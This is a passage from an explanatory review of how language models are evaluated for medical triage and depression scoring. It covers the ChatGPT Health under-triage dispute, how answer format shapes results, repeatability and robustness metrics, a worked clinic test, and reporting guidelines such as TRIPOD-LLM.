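The asthma failures are still worrying. In its explanations, the model identified a mildly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough. But it treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies but failed when the danger lay in how the illness would develop. That fits the data, but two conditions are limited evidence for it.

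### Reassurance, race and sex

On the borderline vignettes, the team counted how often an answer differed from the baseline answer for the same vignette. This happened in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without a comment from another person and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Each variant ran only once, so any single difference could be chance. But chance would affect both groups equally, so the 3.3% is a rough measure of how often answers change by chance, and the comments clearly had an effect beyond that.

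The results show that a bystander's opinion can move a borderline answer, but not that reassurance in particular makes the advice less urgent. The abstract attributes the shifts to family or friends who played down the symptoms, and reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care. But the comments included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and the published tables do not separate the two. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and those 40 include the 8 that happened without any comment. Of the 32 answers that shifted when there was a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable.

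In the urgent and emergency vignettes with one correct level, the comments did not measurably increase under-triage, which was 17.9% without them and 13.4% with them.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and white patients in 16 of 112. The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of 8 percentage points for Black patients to a disadvantage of 14. The net difference of three answers equals the difference on one vignette, ketoacidosis with test results, where the model under-triaged the Black patient in 4 of 8 answers and the white patient in 1 of 8. The prompt stated a patient's race only if the patient was Black, so the comparison was with patients of unstated race. The under-triage counts for women and men were also 19 and 16, respectively.

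### The crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American suicide and crisis lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only his symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when the message also contained normal results from routine blood tests.

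Normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer, so this is a clear failure of robustness. An evaluation that recorded only the triage letter would have missed it, because ChatGPT Health chose C, which the physicians considered acceptable, in all 32 answers.

The team then tested five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, which with two from the main study made seven.

| Scenario | Banner, with test results | Banner, without test results |
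|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of taking pills | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Wish not to wake up, worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The second row shows the opposite effect, so test results do not always switch the banner off. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the banner was "paradoxically inverted", appearing more often for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Their claim rests mostly on the antidepressant scenario, which produced 23 of the 41 banners. The paper and its supplement are also inconsistent about whether the patient in another scenario had a method in mind. The stronger finding is that the banner was missing from 183 of 224 answers to people with suicidal thoughts, in no pattern a user could have predicted.

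### A forced letter and a free answer

A peer reviewer had suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers into categories afterwards. Ramaswamy replied that a fixed letter made the coding reproducible and less subjective, and acknowledged that the team had not tried any other prompts. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried several other prompts in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia.

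The researchers began with 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. In one, about an asthma attack, the researchers kept the clinical facts the same and changed only the answer format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
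| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

None of the prompt's other restrictions, such as the ban on clarifying questions, had a comparable effect. But the letter did not cause the failures alone. When the researchers rewrote the message as a patient might, as briefly as possible, all five models chose the emergency letter in all five of their runs. (Those runs also used different background instructions, so the wording may not deserve all the credit.)

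Across all 17 scenarios, the models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation improves triage accuracy. The latest version withdraws that as a general claim because a closer replication found the opposite.

### The original vignettes in four formats

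For the replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the baseline variant of each of the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes. They varied the wording and the answer format separately and ran six models on each combination. They had a language model rewrite the vignettes in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked every rewrite. Eight of the 60 rewrites had changed the content or the apparent urgency and had to be replaced.

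| Wording and answer format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now did worse, especially on the emergencies. The change in overall accuracy was small, and in the original wording it was well within what chance could produce. The emergency rates changed much more, but they come from the same four vignettes as the 52% and are just as fragile. Most of the increase came from two of those vignettes, ketoacidosis without test results and asthma with test results.

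Both of the paper's results can be true because much of the advice fell between two letters. When the diabetic patient had no test results, the models' free-text advice was typically to check his glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The scale has no letter for "today", since C allows a wait of up to 48 hours and D means now. The model has to round the advice up or down if the prompt requires a letter, and a judge has to do it afterwards if the model answers in free text.

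For that patient, the models rounded up to D in all 12 runs, while the judges rounded most of the free-text answers down to C. In the earlier asthma scenario, the free-text answers plainly recommended emergency care, so the judges had little to round, but three of the models usually chose a less urgent letter. The letters therefore hid good advice in the asthma case and made cautious advice look more decisive in the other.

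The direction of the format effect also varies from model to model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a companion paper by Fraile Navarro and other colleagues, tested small open models on these vignettes. A 12-billion-parameter model did better with multiple choice than with free text, while a 4-billion-parameter model did worse. Shuffling which letter stood for which option brought the smaller model back to its free-text accuracy, so its lower multiple-choice accuracy apparently came from the letter labels rather than the medical content.

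Even an instruction meant to help can change how the models rank. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long prompt telling each model to reason like a frontline clinician. GPT-5.3 Instant, the least accurate of the six models in free text at 74.2%, rose to 90.0%, the highest score in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. These scores come from a single run, but the changes are larger than any difference between the six models in the main comparison.

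### Turning prose into four categories

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the free-text answers. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. The instruction to ignore such advice matters because, by a keyword count, about 60% of the answers made emergency care conditional on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading. All 48 judgements that counted as emergency under-triage in the patient's wording were a C.

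The judges often disagreed about such answers. Of the six free-text answers about the diabetic patient without test results in the original wording, one judge counted one as recommending emergency care, and the other counted five. Over all four emergency vignettes in that format, the same answers gave an under-triage rate of 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other. The published 35.4% is the average. This disagreement seems to support Ramaswamy's argument that letters make coding less subjective, although it does not excuse testing only one prompt.

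Fraile Navarro and colleagues sometimes claim more than their design supports. They write that "the identical advice" scored differently as prose and as a letter, but each format produced a new answer, so the advice may have changed too, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. A simple extension would be to have a model answer in prose and then, in the same conversation, ask it which letter matches that answer. If it usually chose D, the judges had rated its prose as less urgent than it was, whereas if it usually chose C, the model had in fact under-triaged the case.

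A conditional plan also leaves part of the triage to the patient. "Go if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who has test strips and will use them, but less good for someone who reads only the first line, feels a bit better and goes to bed without testing.

Another option is to use neither letters nor judges. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best were right on 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. Bontrup does not think these models should replace existing triage software. But probabilities make the rounding visible, because a developer has to decide how probable an emergency must be before the software sends someone to hospital.

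### The physician who disagreed with the benchmark

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician co-author check 24 of the free-text answers without seeing the judges' labels. They deliberately included many difficult answers in this sample. Of the 23 answers with a usable rating, the physician considered 20 safe but matched both judges' labels on only 4.

In a second review of 15 disputed answers, the physician assessed separately what the model had recommended and what it should have recommended. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended in all 15 cases, but chose a level of care within the Mount Sinai range in only 6. So the physician mostly disagreed with the benchmark rather than with how the judges read the answers. Because the 15 answers were chosen for earlier disagreements, these results can't be used to estimate how often doctors would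 reject the benchmark.

The most important disagreement was over asthma, which the physician did not consider a clear D. The patient had used his inhaler four times with only partial relief, but could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers behind the 52% rate. Without it, the rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues have good grounds for the D label on one of the two asthma vignettes. It includes a raised carbon dioxide level and a much reduced peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out), which they treat as signs of approaching respiratory failure. The second vignette is also labelled D but leaves out those measurements. Excluding only the second vignette gives 18 of 48, or 38%. Each side set its own standard, and a panel of emergency physicians with no stake in either paper could probably settle the disagreement quickly.

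### What the format does not explain

The reply weakens the case for 52% as a general figure, but it does not clear ChatGPT Health. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six other models chose D in all 12 runs with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of its 16 answers to the same vignette, including the baseline variant that the other models received. The format was the same, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the smaller model that the product used.

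Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's answers to the four baseline variants, only one of which was under-triaged. This comparison matches the wording, but four single answers are a very weak basis for it. The baseline answer to the symptoms-only asthma vignette was the only D among that vignette's 16 variants. If it had been under-triaged like the other 15, the baseline rate would have been 50% instead of 25%.

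The replication also left out the comments from friends and relatives because it used only baseline variants, and these comments can matter more than the replication suggests. In a smaller test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without test results. It recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without a comment but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

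### Real users and later versions

When the study came out, an OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. This is a fair objection to the format, but OpenAI did not offer a triage error rate from such conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have published a response to the Australian paper.

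The two groups expect real conversations to change the results in opposite directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients give less complete information than a clinician's vignette, so the product would be unlikely to do better with them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask for what is missing. In their free-text test, 37% of answers included at least one question for the patient, but nobody replied. They propose scripting the patient's replies so that researchers can score the advice at the end of the conversation.

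Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some people left out important details, and some misread the advice. The experiment did not test ChatGPT Health, and neither of the triage studies involved patients, so it is not known how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use.

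OpenAI has since changed the product that the Mount Sinai team tested. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that its newer GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, and that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in answers written by other physicians, but it gave no under-triage rate. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a redesigned product for American users on 23 July, running on newer models. No independent triage test of the redesigned product seems to have appeared yet. The closest is the July test of ChatGPT-5.5 on respiratory questions, which used the ordinary website.

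A new test would also have to cover conversations outside the dedicated health section. OpenAI found that among people with access to the original version of that section, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT.

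## How to test and report the three criteria before deployment

Before a clinic uses a language model to score patients like Ruth Hale, it needs evidence about its own decision, its own patients and the exact software it will run. Published studies seldom provide this. Many tested a model that has since been replaced, averaged more runs than a clinic would pay for, or used invented patients. A clinic or developer can collect the evidence in a single study if it sets the design and the acceptable results before seeing any scores.

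### The use, the configuration and the meaning of failure

The study begins with a written statement of the decision the score will inform, such as "nurses will offer a full assessment to anyone with an estimated PHQ-9 of 10 or more". Tracking Ruth's recovery would be a different use and need different evidence. For example, in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate 13 features of spoken diaries that 279 Korean call-centre workers kept for 15 days. Workers reported more stress than usual on days when they talked about other people more than usual, but those who talked about other people more in general were not measurably more stressed than their colleagues. That feature may help track one person over time, but there is little sign that it helps compare people.

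The next step is to freeze the configuration. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system holds only for the exact configuration that produced it. For Ruth's clinic, the configuration includes the dated model version, the prompt, the temperature, the transcription software, the number of runs, the rule for combining them, and what happens when the model returns no usable score.

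Pan and colleagues also require a definition of failure and a description of the conditions in which the system will work. The clinic might define a failure as a score below 10 for a depressed patient, and limit the tool to adults who speak English and have talked for at least five minutes.

### The criterion and the patients

The criterion depends on how the score will be used. If the score is meant to replace the questionnaire, the criterion can be the questionnaire itself, filled in by the patient on the same day. If it is meant to find people with depression, the criterion should be a diagnostic interview by a clinician who has not seen the score. At least two clinicians should assess some of the same patients, so that the study also measures how much they disagree.

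The recording and the criterion should not be closer in topic or time in the study than they will be in practice. Jeong and colleagues asked the workers to talk about their stress and then rate it immediately. A model will probably detect stress more easily in such a recording than in a conversation about sleep and work.

The patients should come from the clinic, and the developers should not have used any of them to refine the prompt. The study needs enough patients on each side of the cut-off. If a tool detects 45 of 50 depressed patients, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. If it detects 180 of 200, its sensitivity is the same, but the interval narrows to 85% to 93%. A clinic where one patient in five is depressed would need to recruit about 1,000 consecutive patients to find 200 with depression. It can save effort by recruiting extra depressed patients,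 but their illness should be as severe as that of its usual depressed patients. Very ill patients are easy to tell from healthy ones, so including too many of them will make the tool look better than it is.

### Runs, prompts and altered transcripts

The researchers then have the tool score every patient's transcript several times without changing anything. They should spread these runs over different days, because some verdicts in Suzuki's tests were constant within a day but different the next. They then change one thing at a time, first the wording of the prompt and then the transcript.

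Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics from the 1970s, separates these sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains it with simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models rate each request on a scale from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs per wording, for 7,200 ratings in all. Because the data are simulated, the percentages below illustrate the method and do not describe any real model.

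| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between the requests | 67.5% |
| Some prompts give higher scores overall | 3.3% |
| Some models give higher scores overall | 4.8% |
| Prompts rank the requests differently | 3.2% |
| Models rank the requests differently | 9.5% |
| Combined effects of prompt and model | 5.0% |
| Differences between runs, and anything unexplained | 6.7% |

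With one prompt and one model, repeated runs agree at about 0.93, which most researchers would call excellent. But this figure leaves out the errors that a fixed prompt and model repeat in every run. With those included, reliability falls to 0.74 for ranking the requests and 0.67 for the scores themselves.

A clinic that will only ever use one prompt does not need to try others to measure the repeatability of its scores. But the errors that prompt introduces affect every patient, and the clinic can detect them only by comparing scores with the criterion or by trying other prompts.

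Kishore also uses the variances to work out where extra runs would help most. Five runs with one prompt and one model raise the reliability of the ranking only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs split between two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. This is a good argument for varying the prompt, but the estimates are rough because three models and four prompts are very small samples. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings of the prompt and having two experts confirm beforehand that they all mean the same thing.

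### Validity for the number of runs in use

Validity and reliability both depend on how many runs go into a score, so a study should report them for the number of runs the clinic will use. Jeong and colleagues report reliability as an ICC, which averaged 0.987 across their 13 features for the mean of five runs and 0.942 for a single run. For the least repeatable feature, how much the speakers focused on themselves, the figures were 0.954 and 0.806.

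In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models grade medical students' summaries of patients, but they report the ICC only for the mean of five runs. The small model Mistral 7B had an ICC of 0.88 with the plainest prompt, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to about 0.59 for one run. Its kappa between runs was only 0.32. The averaging explains part of the gap between ICC and kappa, and their version of kappa gives no credit for near misses. Stadler and colleagues suggest that such gaps reflect a systematic bias relative to the human experts, but that cannot be the reason, because both statistics compared the model only with itself.

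The study's accuracy figures, however, come from single runs, so its two halves describe different ways of using the models. It also shows that a model can be repeatable without being valid. With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 1.00 between runs but gave the experts' grade only 59% of the time.

The opposite is also common. In *What Platform Scores Miss*, a study of AI teaching agents in medical education, each model graded every dialogue four times and its final score was the mean, so the results may not hold for a single run. In *Separating LLM repeatability from expert concordance in radiomics quality assessment*, a letter about using ChatGPT to grade imaging research, Yang, Meng and Shen (2026) recommend reporting agreement with experts separately for single runs and for the combined score.

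Averaging, like a majority vote, helps some patients and harms others. Suppose two depressed patients have average scores of 12 and 8 over many runs, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the cut-off is 10. One run flags the first patient 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. The mean of five runs flags them 93% and 7% of the time. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a tool will have the same sensitivity with one run as with five.

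### What to report

| Criterion | What to report |
|---|---|
| Validity | Correlation with the criterion; average difference and limits of agreement; sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off |
| Repeatability | ICC for a single run, or kappa for categories; standard error in points; share of patients whose category changes between two runs |
| Robustness | For each kind of change to the input: average change in score, share of patients whose category changes, and change in sensitivity and specificity |

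Reports should present robustness figures alongside repeatability figures. If 20% of patients change category when the same input is run again, a rate of 21% after rewording does not indicate a robustness problem. The tests should also include changes that ought to affect the score, such as Ruth saying that she no longer enjoys anything.

Every figure needs a confidence interval that allows for the dependence between runs on the same patient. A simple method is the bootstrap. A computer draws patients at random from the study, allowing repeats and keeping all of a patient's runs together, until it has a new sample of the original size. It then recalculates the figure from that sample and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

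Published intervals are sometimes wrong. Jeong and colleagues tested repeatability on 200 diary entries and reported an interval from 0.952 to 0.957 for self-focus. The usual formula gives roughly 0.94 to 0.96 for a sample of that size. Their interval is about as narrow as the formula would give for more than 3,000 entries, close to the size of their full data set. The error does not change their conclusion, because even the lower end of the wider interval is high.

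### Five tests of daily stress scores

Jeong and colleagues argue that researchers too often judge a language model's psychological scores only by how well they predict a questionnaire, even when the questionnaire is flawed. They therefore ran five tests: repeatability, agreement with an older word-counting program, the match with same-day stress, the value added to what was already known about each worker, and a blinded expert review.

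The ratings did well on most of them. Age, sex, personality, depression and similar information explained 13.2% of the variation in daily stress. Adding the word-counting program's results raised this to 16.9%, and adding GPT-5.2's ratings instead raised it to 30.4%. One psychiatrist and two psychologists, who did not know which method had produced each profile of a diary entry, preferred GPT-5.2's in 83.7% of decisions. The researchers selected the entries on which the two methods disagreed most, so that figure applies only to those entries.

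GPT-5.2's anxiety ratings were almost perfectly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.991 for five runs, but their correlation with the older program's ratings was only 0.08. At least one of the two methods must have been measuring something other than anxiety. GPT-5.2's ratings rose on days when workers reported more stress, which supports their validity. The older program was at a disadvantage because it does not support Korean and had to work from GPT-5.2's English translations.

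The framework does not test whether rewording the prompt or the diary entries changes the ratings. The researchers did repeat the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two models' average ratings for each worker correlated at 0.94. This agreement does not establish validity, because two models can agree closely with each other and only moderately with the criterion, as they did in the Scottish speech study.

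### A consistency score with full marks for failure

The most detailed set of reliability measures comes from outside medicine. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. The tasks involved web research and customer service. The Princeton team defined 12 metrics in four groups:

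- Consistency covers whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- Robustness covers accuracy after software faults, after changes of data format and after rewording of the instructions. Each is divided by the ordinary accuracy and capped at 1.
- Predictability covers whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined measure called the Brier score.
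- Safety covers how often the model breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The formula for consistent outcomes starts from the variance of a result that can only be a success or a failure. If p is the success rate on a task, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives:

consistency on one task = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

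The model's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, as in the study, the possible values are:

| Correct runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A model that always fails has a success rate, p, of 0 on every task. Its consistency is (0 − 1)², or 1, the same as that of a model that always succeeds. If its stated confidence is also zero each time, its Brier score is perfect.

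Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, reasonably arguing that a system that always fails on the same tasks is easier to guard against than one that fails unpredictably. They also say that the metrics should complement accuracy, not replace it. Quoting the reliability score alone is dangerous. A model would have an overall reliability score of 1 if it succeeded on the same 10% of tasks every time, worked in exactly the same way on each run, was unaffected by any disturbance, and correctly predicted which tasks it would fail.

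The formula also fits clinical scores badly in two ways. It records only whether an answer is right, so a model that told a patient having a heart attack to stay at home in one run and to see a doctor within weeks in the next, both wrong, would score as perfectly consistent. Chance also raises the result when there are only five runs, so a model that guessed at random between right and wrong would average 0.20 instead of 0. Similarly, the cap on robustness would give the maximum score to the mammography model, which became slightly more accurate after rewording but changed many of its answers.

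Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall average because an average hides rare catastrophes. A triage study should likewise report the number of emergencies sent home on its own line.

### Why an ICC of 0.75 is not a safety limit

Researchers use different labels for the same ICC. Jeong and colleagues follow a convention in which any ICC of 0.75 or above is excellent, so 0.80 is excellent in their paper but only good on Koo and Li's bands. Neither set of labels is based on the number of patients harmed.

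The consequences of an ICC depend on where the cut-off lies. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that neither of two runs gives higher scores overall.

| ICC of a single run | Cut-off at the average score: patients who change category on a second run | Cut-off that flags one patient in ten: flagged patients not flagged on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 31% |
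| 0.95 | 10% | 22% |

A tool with an ICC of 0.75 that flags the highest-scoring tenth of patients would flag only about half of them a second time. Many clinicians would find that unacceptable for suicide risk, however the ICC is labelled. The same ICC might be fine for research that compares the averages of large groups.

A better limit is based on the decision the score informs. A clinic can estimate how many patients a year would get a different result by chance, and compare this with the number under its current method. If patients who fill in the PHQ-9 twice in one week change category 12% of the time, a 2% limit for the model would be unfair. The limit should also depend on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect, since Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters more when no one does.

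A model can also meet every conventional benchmark and still be biased. In Kishore's simulation, the combined scores correlated with the human raters' average at 0.88 and agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. Yet the models gave longer texts higher scores than the humans did, a bias Kishore had built into the data. It appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with the length of each text. A clinic can run the same check for length, age, accent or anything else that should not affect a depression score.

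### A report for an invented tool

Suppose Ruth's clinic tests a tool that estimates a patient's PHQ-9 score from an intake conversation. Once deployed, the tool will run once per patient, and everyone with an estimated score of 10 or more will get a full assessment. For the test, the clinic recruits 400 patients, half of whom score at least 10 on the questionnaire itself, and runs the tool five times on each transcript. The validity figures come from the first run only.

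| Test | Result (95% confidence interval) | Limit set in advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity:** correlation with PHQ-9 | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) | None | – |
| Average difference from PHQ-9 | +0.6 points (0.2 to 1.0) | Within 1.5 points | Pass |
| Limits of agreement | −6.5 to 7.7 points | None | – |
| Sensitivity | 84% (78% to 88%) | At least 75% | Pass |
| Specificity | 76% (70% to 81%) | At least 65% | Pass |
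| **Repeatability:** ICC of a single run | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | None | – |
| Patients who change category between the first two runs | 20% (16% to 24%) | At most 10% | **Fail** |
| **Robustness:** irrelevant details added, change in score | +0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.5) | Within 1 point | Pass |
| Irrelevant details added, change in sensitivity | −1 point (−7 to 5) | Loss of at most 5 points | Unclear |
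| Irrelevant details added, change in specificity | 0 points (−6 to 6) | Loss of at most 5 points | Unclear |
| Loss of enjoyment added, change in score | +2.4 points (2.0 to 2.8) | A rise | Pass |

The clinic applies each limit to the whole confidence interval, so a good result from too few patients does not count as a pass.

The clinic should not use this tool as planned. Its sensitivity and specificity are acceptable, and its ICC would count as good or excellent, but one patient in five would get a different decision if the tool were run again. The tool is also unsuitable for tracking treatment, because a single run has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Two scores for the same patient must differ by more than 7 points before the difference is clearly more than noise, so Ruth's score could fall from 17 to 11 even if she had not improved.

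Poor repeatability also made part of the robustness test inconclusive, because so many patients change category by chance that a sample of 400 is too small to rule out a harmful effect of irrelevant details. Running each version of the transcript several times would narrow the intervals.

Averaging five runs would lower the share of patients who change category to about 10%, and reaching 5% would take about 20 runs. If the clinic averages runs, it has to recalculate sensitivity and specificity for the average, which is in effect a different tool. It should then confirm the result on new patients.

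### Sending disagreements to a clinician

Another option is to run the tool twice and send the patient to a clinician whenever the two results fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Pan and colleagues consider a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person.

In the invented study, this rule would refer 80 of the 400 patients to a clinician. The first run missed 32 of the 200 depressed patients. In the second run, 19 of those 32 scored above the cut-off, so they would be referred. The other 13 scored below it both times. The clinic would send them home, and their wrong results would look more certain than before because both runs gave the same result.

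Adding runs increases the number of referrals. If any disagreement among five runs led to a referral, about 42% of the patients would need a clinician, and the tool would save much less work.

The rule catches errors that vary from run to run but misses those that repeat. ChatGPT-5.5 repeated most of its bad answers to respiratory questions, so the rule would have helped little there. A second model may miss repeated errors too, because models often share faults. The clinic should therefore also have a clinician review a random sample of the patients whom every run classed as not depressed, to estimate how many of them were depressed.

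A hospital that runs its own model can sometimes measure uncertainty from a single run by reading the probability the model gives to each possible score. Shyr and colleagues used such probabilities in their study of diagnostic reasoning, but averaged the uncertainty over all the words of a long answer. For a depression score, the probabilities at the point where the model writes the number are more useful. They are less informative if the model reasons at length first, because the reasoning may already have determined the score, and the model might reason differently in another run.

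### Testing again after a change

A new model version can change the scores even if the prompt and the patients stay the same. Based on Kishore's simulated variances, two ratings of the same text by one model would differ with a standard deviation of 0.46 points on the 0-to-5 scale. If two different models rated the text with the same prompt, the standard deviation would be 0.92, so replacing the model would cause about twice as much disagreement as running it again.

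Providers sometimes update commercial models without notice. Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and dates of access, keeping the raw outputs, and preferring models with downloadable weights where possible. Stadler and colleagues name the version "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" rather than just GPT-4o. Using a fixed version only helps temporarily, because providers eventually withdraw old versions.

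Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. A new model or prompt can affect validity, reliability and robustness, so the clinic should repeat all three tests. If only the transcription software changes, the clinic can start by comparing scores from the old and new transcripts of the same recordings. It can then repeat the validity study if the scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs on the same transcript.

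To detect unannounced changes to the tool, the clinic can keep a private set of old transcripts and score them again every month. With the invented tool, about 20% of patients change category between runs even when the tool has not changed. In a set of 200 transcripts, a rate above 26% would be unusual and worth investigating. The clinic would then need to compare the new scores with the criterion to find out whether the tool had become worse, since the new scores might be closer to the truth.

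The clinic also cannot detect a change in its patients by testing on old transcripts. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals, because a system can become less reliable as conditions change from those of the original test. If the clinic starts to see teenagers, or patients who speak through an interpreter, it needs new questionnaire scores from those patients.

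A model update can also make one patient's scores hard to compare over time. If a patient scored 17 in March and 12 in June, and the model changed in May, the five-point drop may reflect the update rather than her treatment. The clinic should store the model version with every score. If it has kept the March transcript, it should score it again with the new version before comparing the March and June results.

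## What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

The hypothetical depression tool had acceptable sensitivity and specificity, but one patient in five changed category when the clinic ran it again. TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI, the two guidelines that best fit a study of this tool, call for a full account of its accuracy. Neither clearly requires the developer to report how often patients change category on a repeat run, so a developer could publish a favourable study that leaves out the tool's main fault.

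A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should contain. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so a paper can satisfy every item while describing a bad tool. It still affects what researchers measure, because a missing result is easier to notice when it is on the checklist.

### TRIPOD-LLM

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, adapted an older checklist written for medical prediction models. The new checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain study designs or tasks. They say earlier guidelines missed variability in model predictions, among other things, but their own checklist covers it in little detail.

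The nearest item to repeatability is 6c, on how the researchers generated the model's text. It covers settings such as temperature and "any prompt engineering (including consistency of outputs)". There is no mention of a number of runs or a statistic, so a sentence saying that the outputs seemed consistent would arguably be enough. The item also does not apply to the category of studies that evaluate a model as part of a clinical workflow, where repeatability matters most. (A study can belong to more than one category, so some of these would still have to report it.)

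Item 7a lists consistency alongside relevance and accuracy as a measure of output quality. It applies to long answers, information retrieval, documents, summaries and translations, but not to classification or outcome forecasting. Depression categories, cardiac risk groups and triage levels are all classifications. Gallifant and colleagues also count multiple-choice answers as classification. In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, item 7a would therefore cover a model's free-text triage advice but not the same model's multiple-choice answer for the same patient. Under item 17, all studies should report performance on the measures in 7a, even studies to which 7a does not apply.

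The checklist is much clearer about people. Researchers have to report how well human assessors agreed with one another and, if annotators labelled the data, how well they performed. A study in which two psychiatrists set the reference answers therefore has to report how well they agreed, but the checklist mentions the model's agreement with itself only in a parenthesis.

No item covers robustness. The closest is 19e, which concerns how users should handle poor or missing input, such as a bad transcript. Researchers could describe this without testing how a bad transcript affects the scores.

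Other items would help a reader judge the studies described earlier. Researchers must report the model's version, the date they used a closed model, and the data they used to develop their prompts. The last item would show whether they had refined their prompts on the same patients they used for testing, as in Safranek's study.

These details come from the version published in January 2025. Gallifant and colleagues set up a panel to review the checklist every three months and expected the printed version to go out of date. An item on repeated runs for classification would be a small addition to the checklist.

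### STARD-AI and the missing item on reproducibility

STARD is the standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test with a reference standard (another name for a criterion). After consulting more than 240 people, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extended it to AI with 18 new or modified items in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

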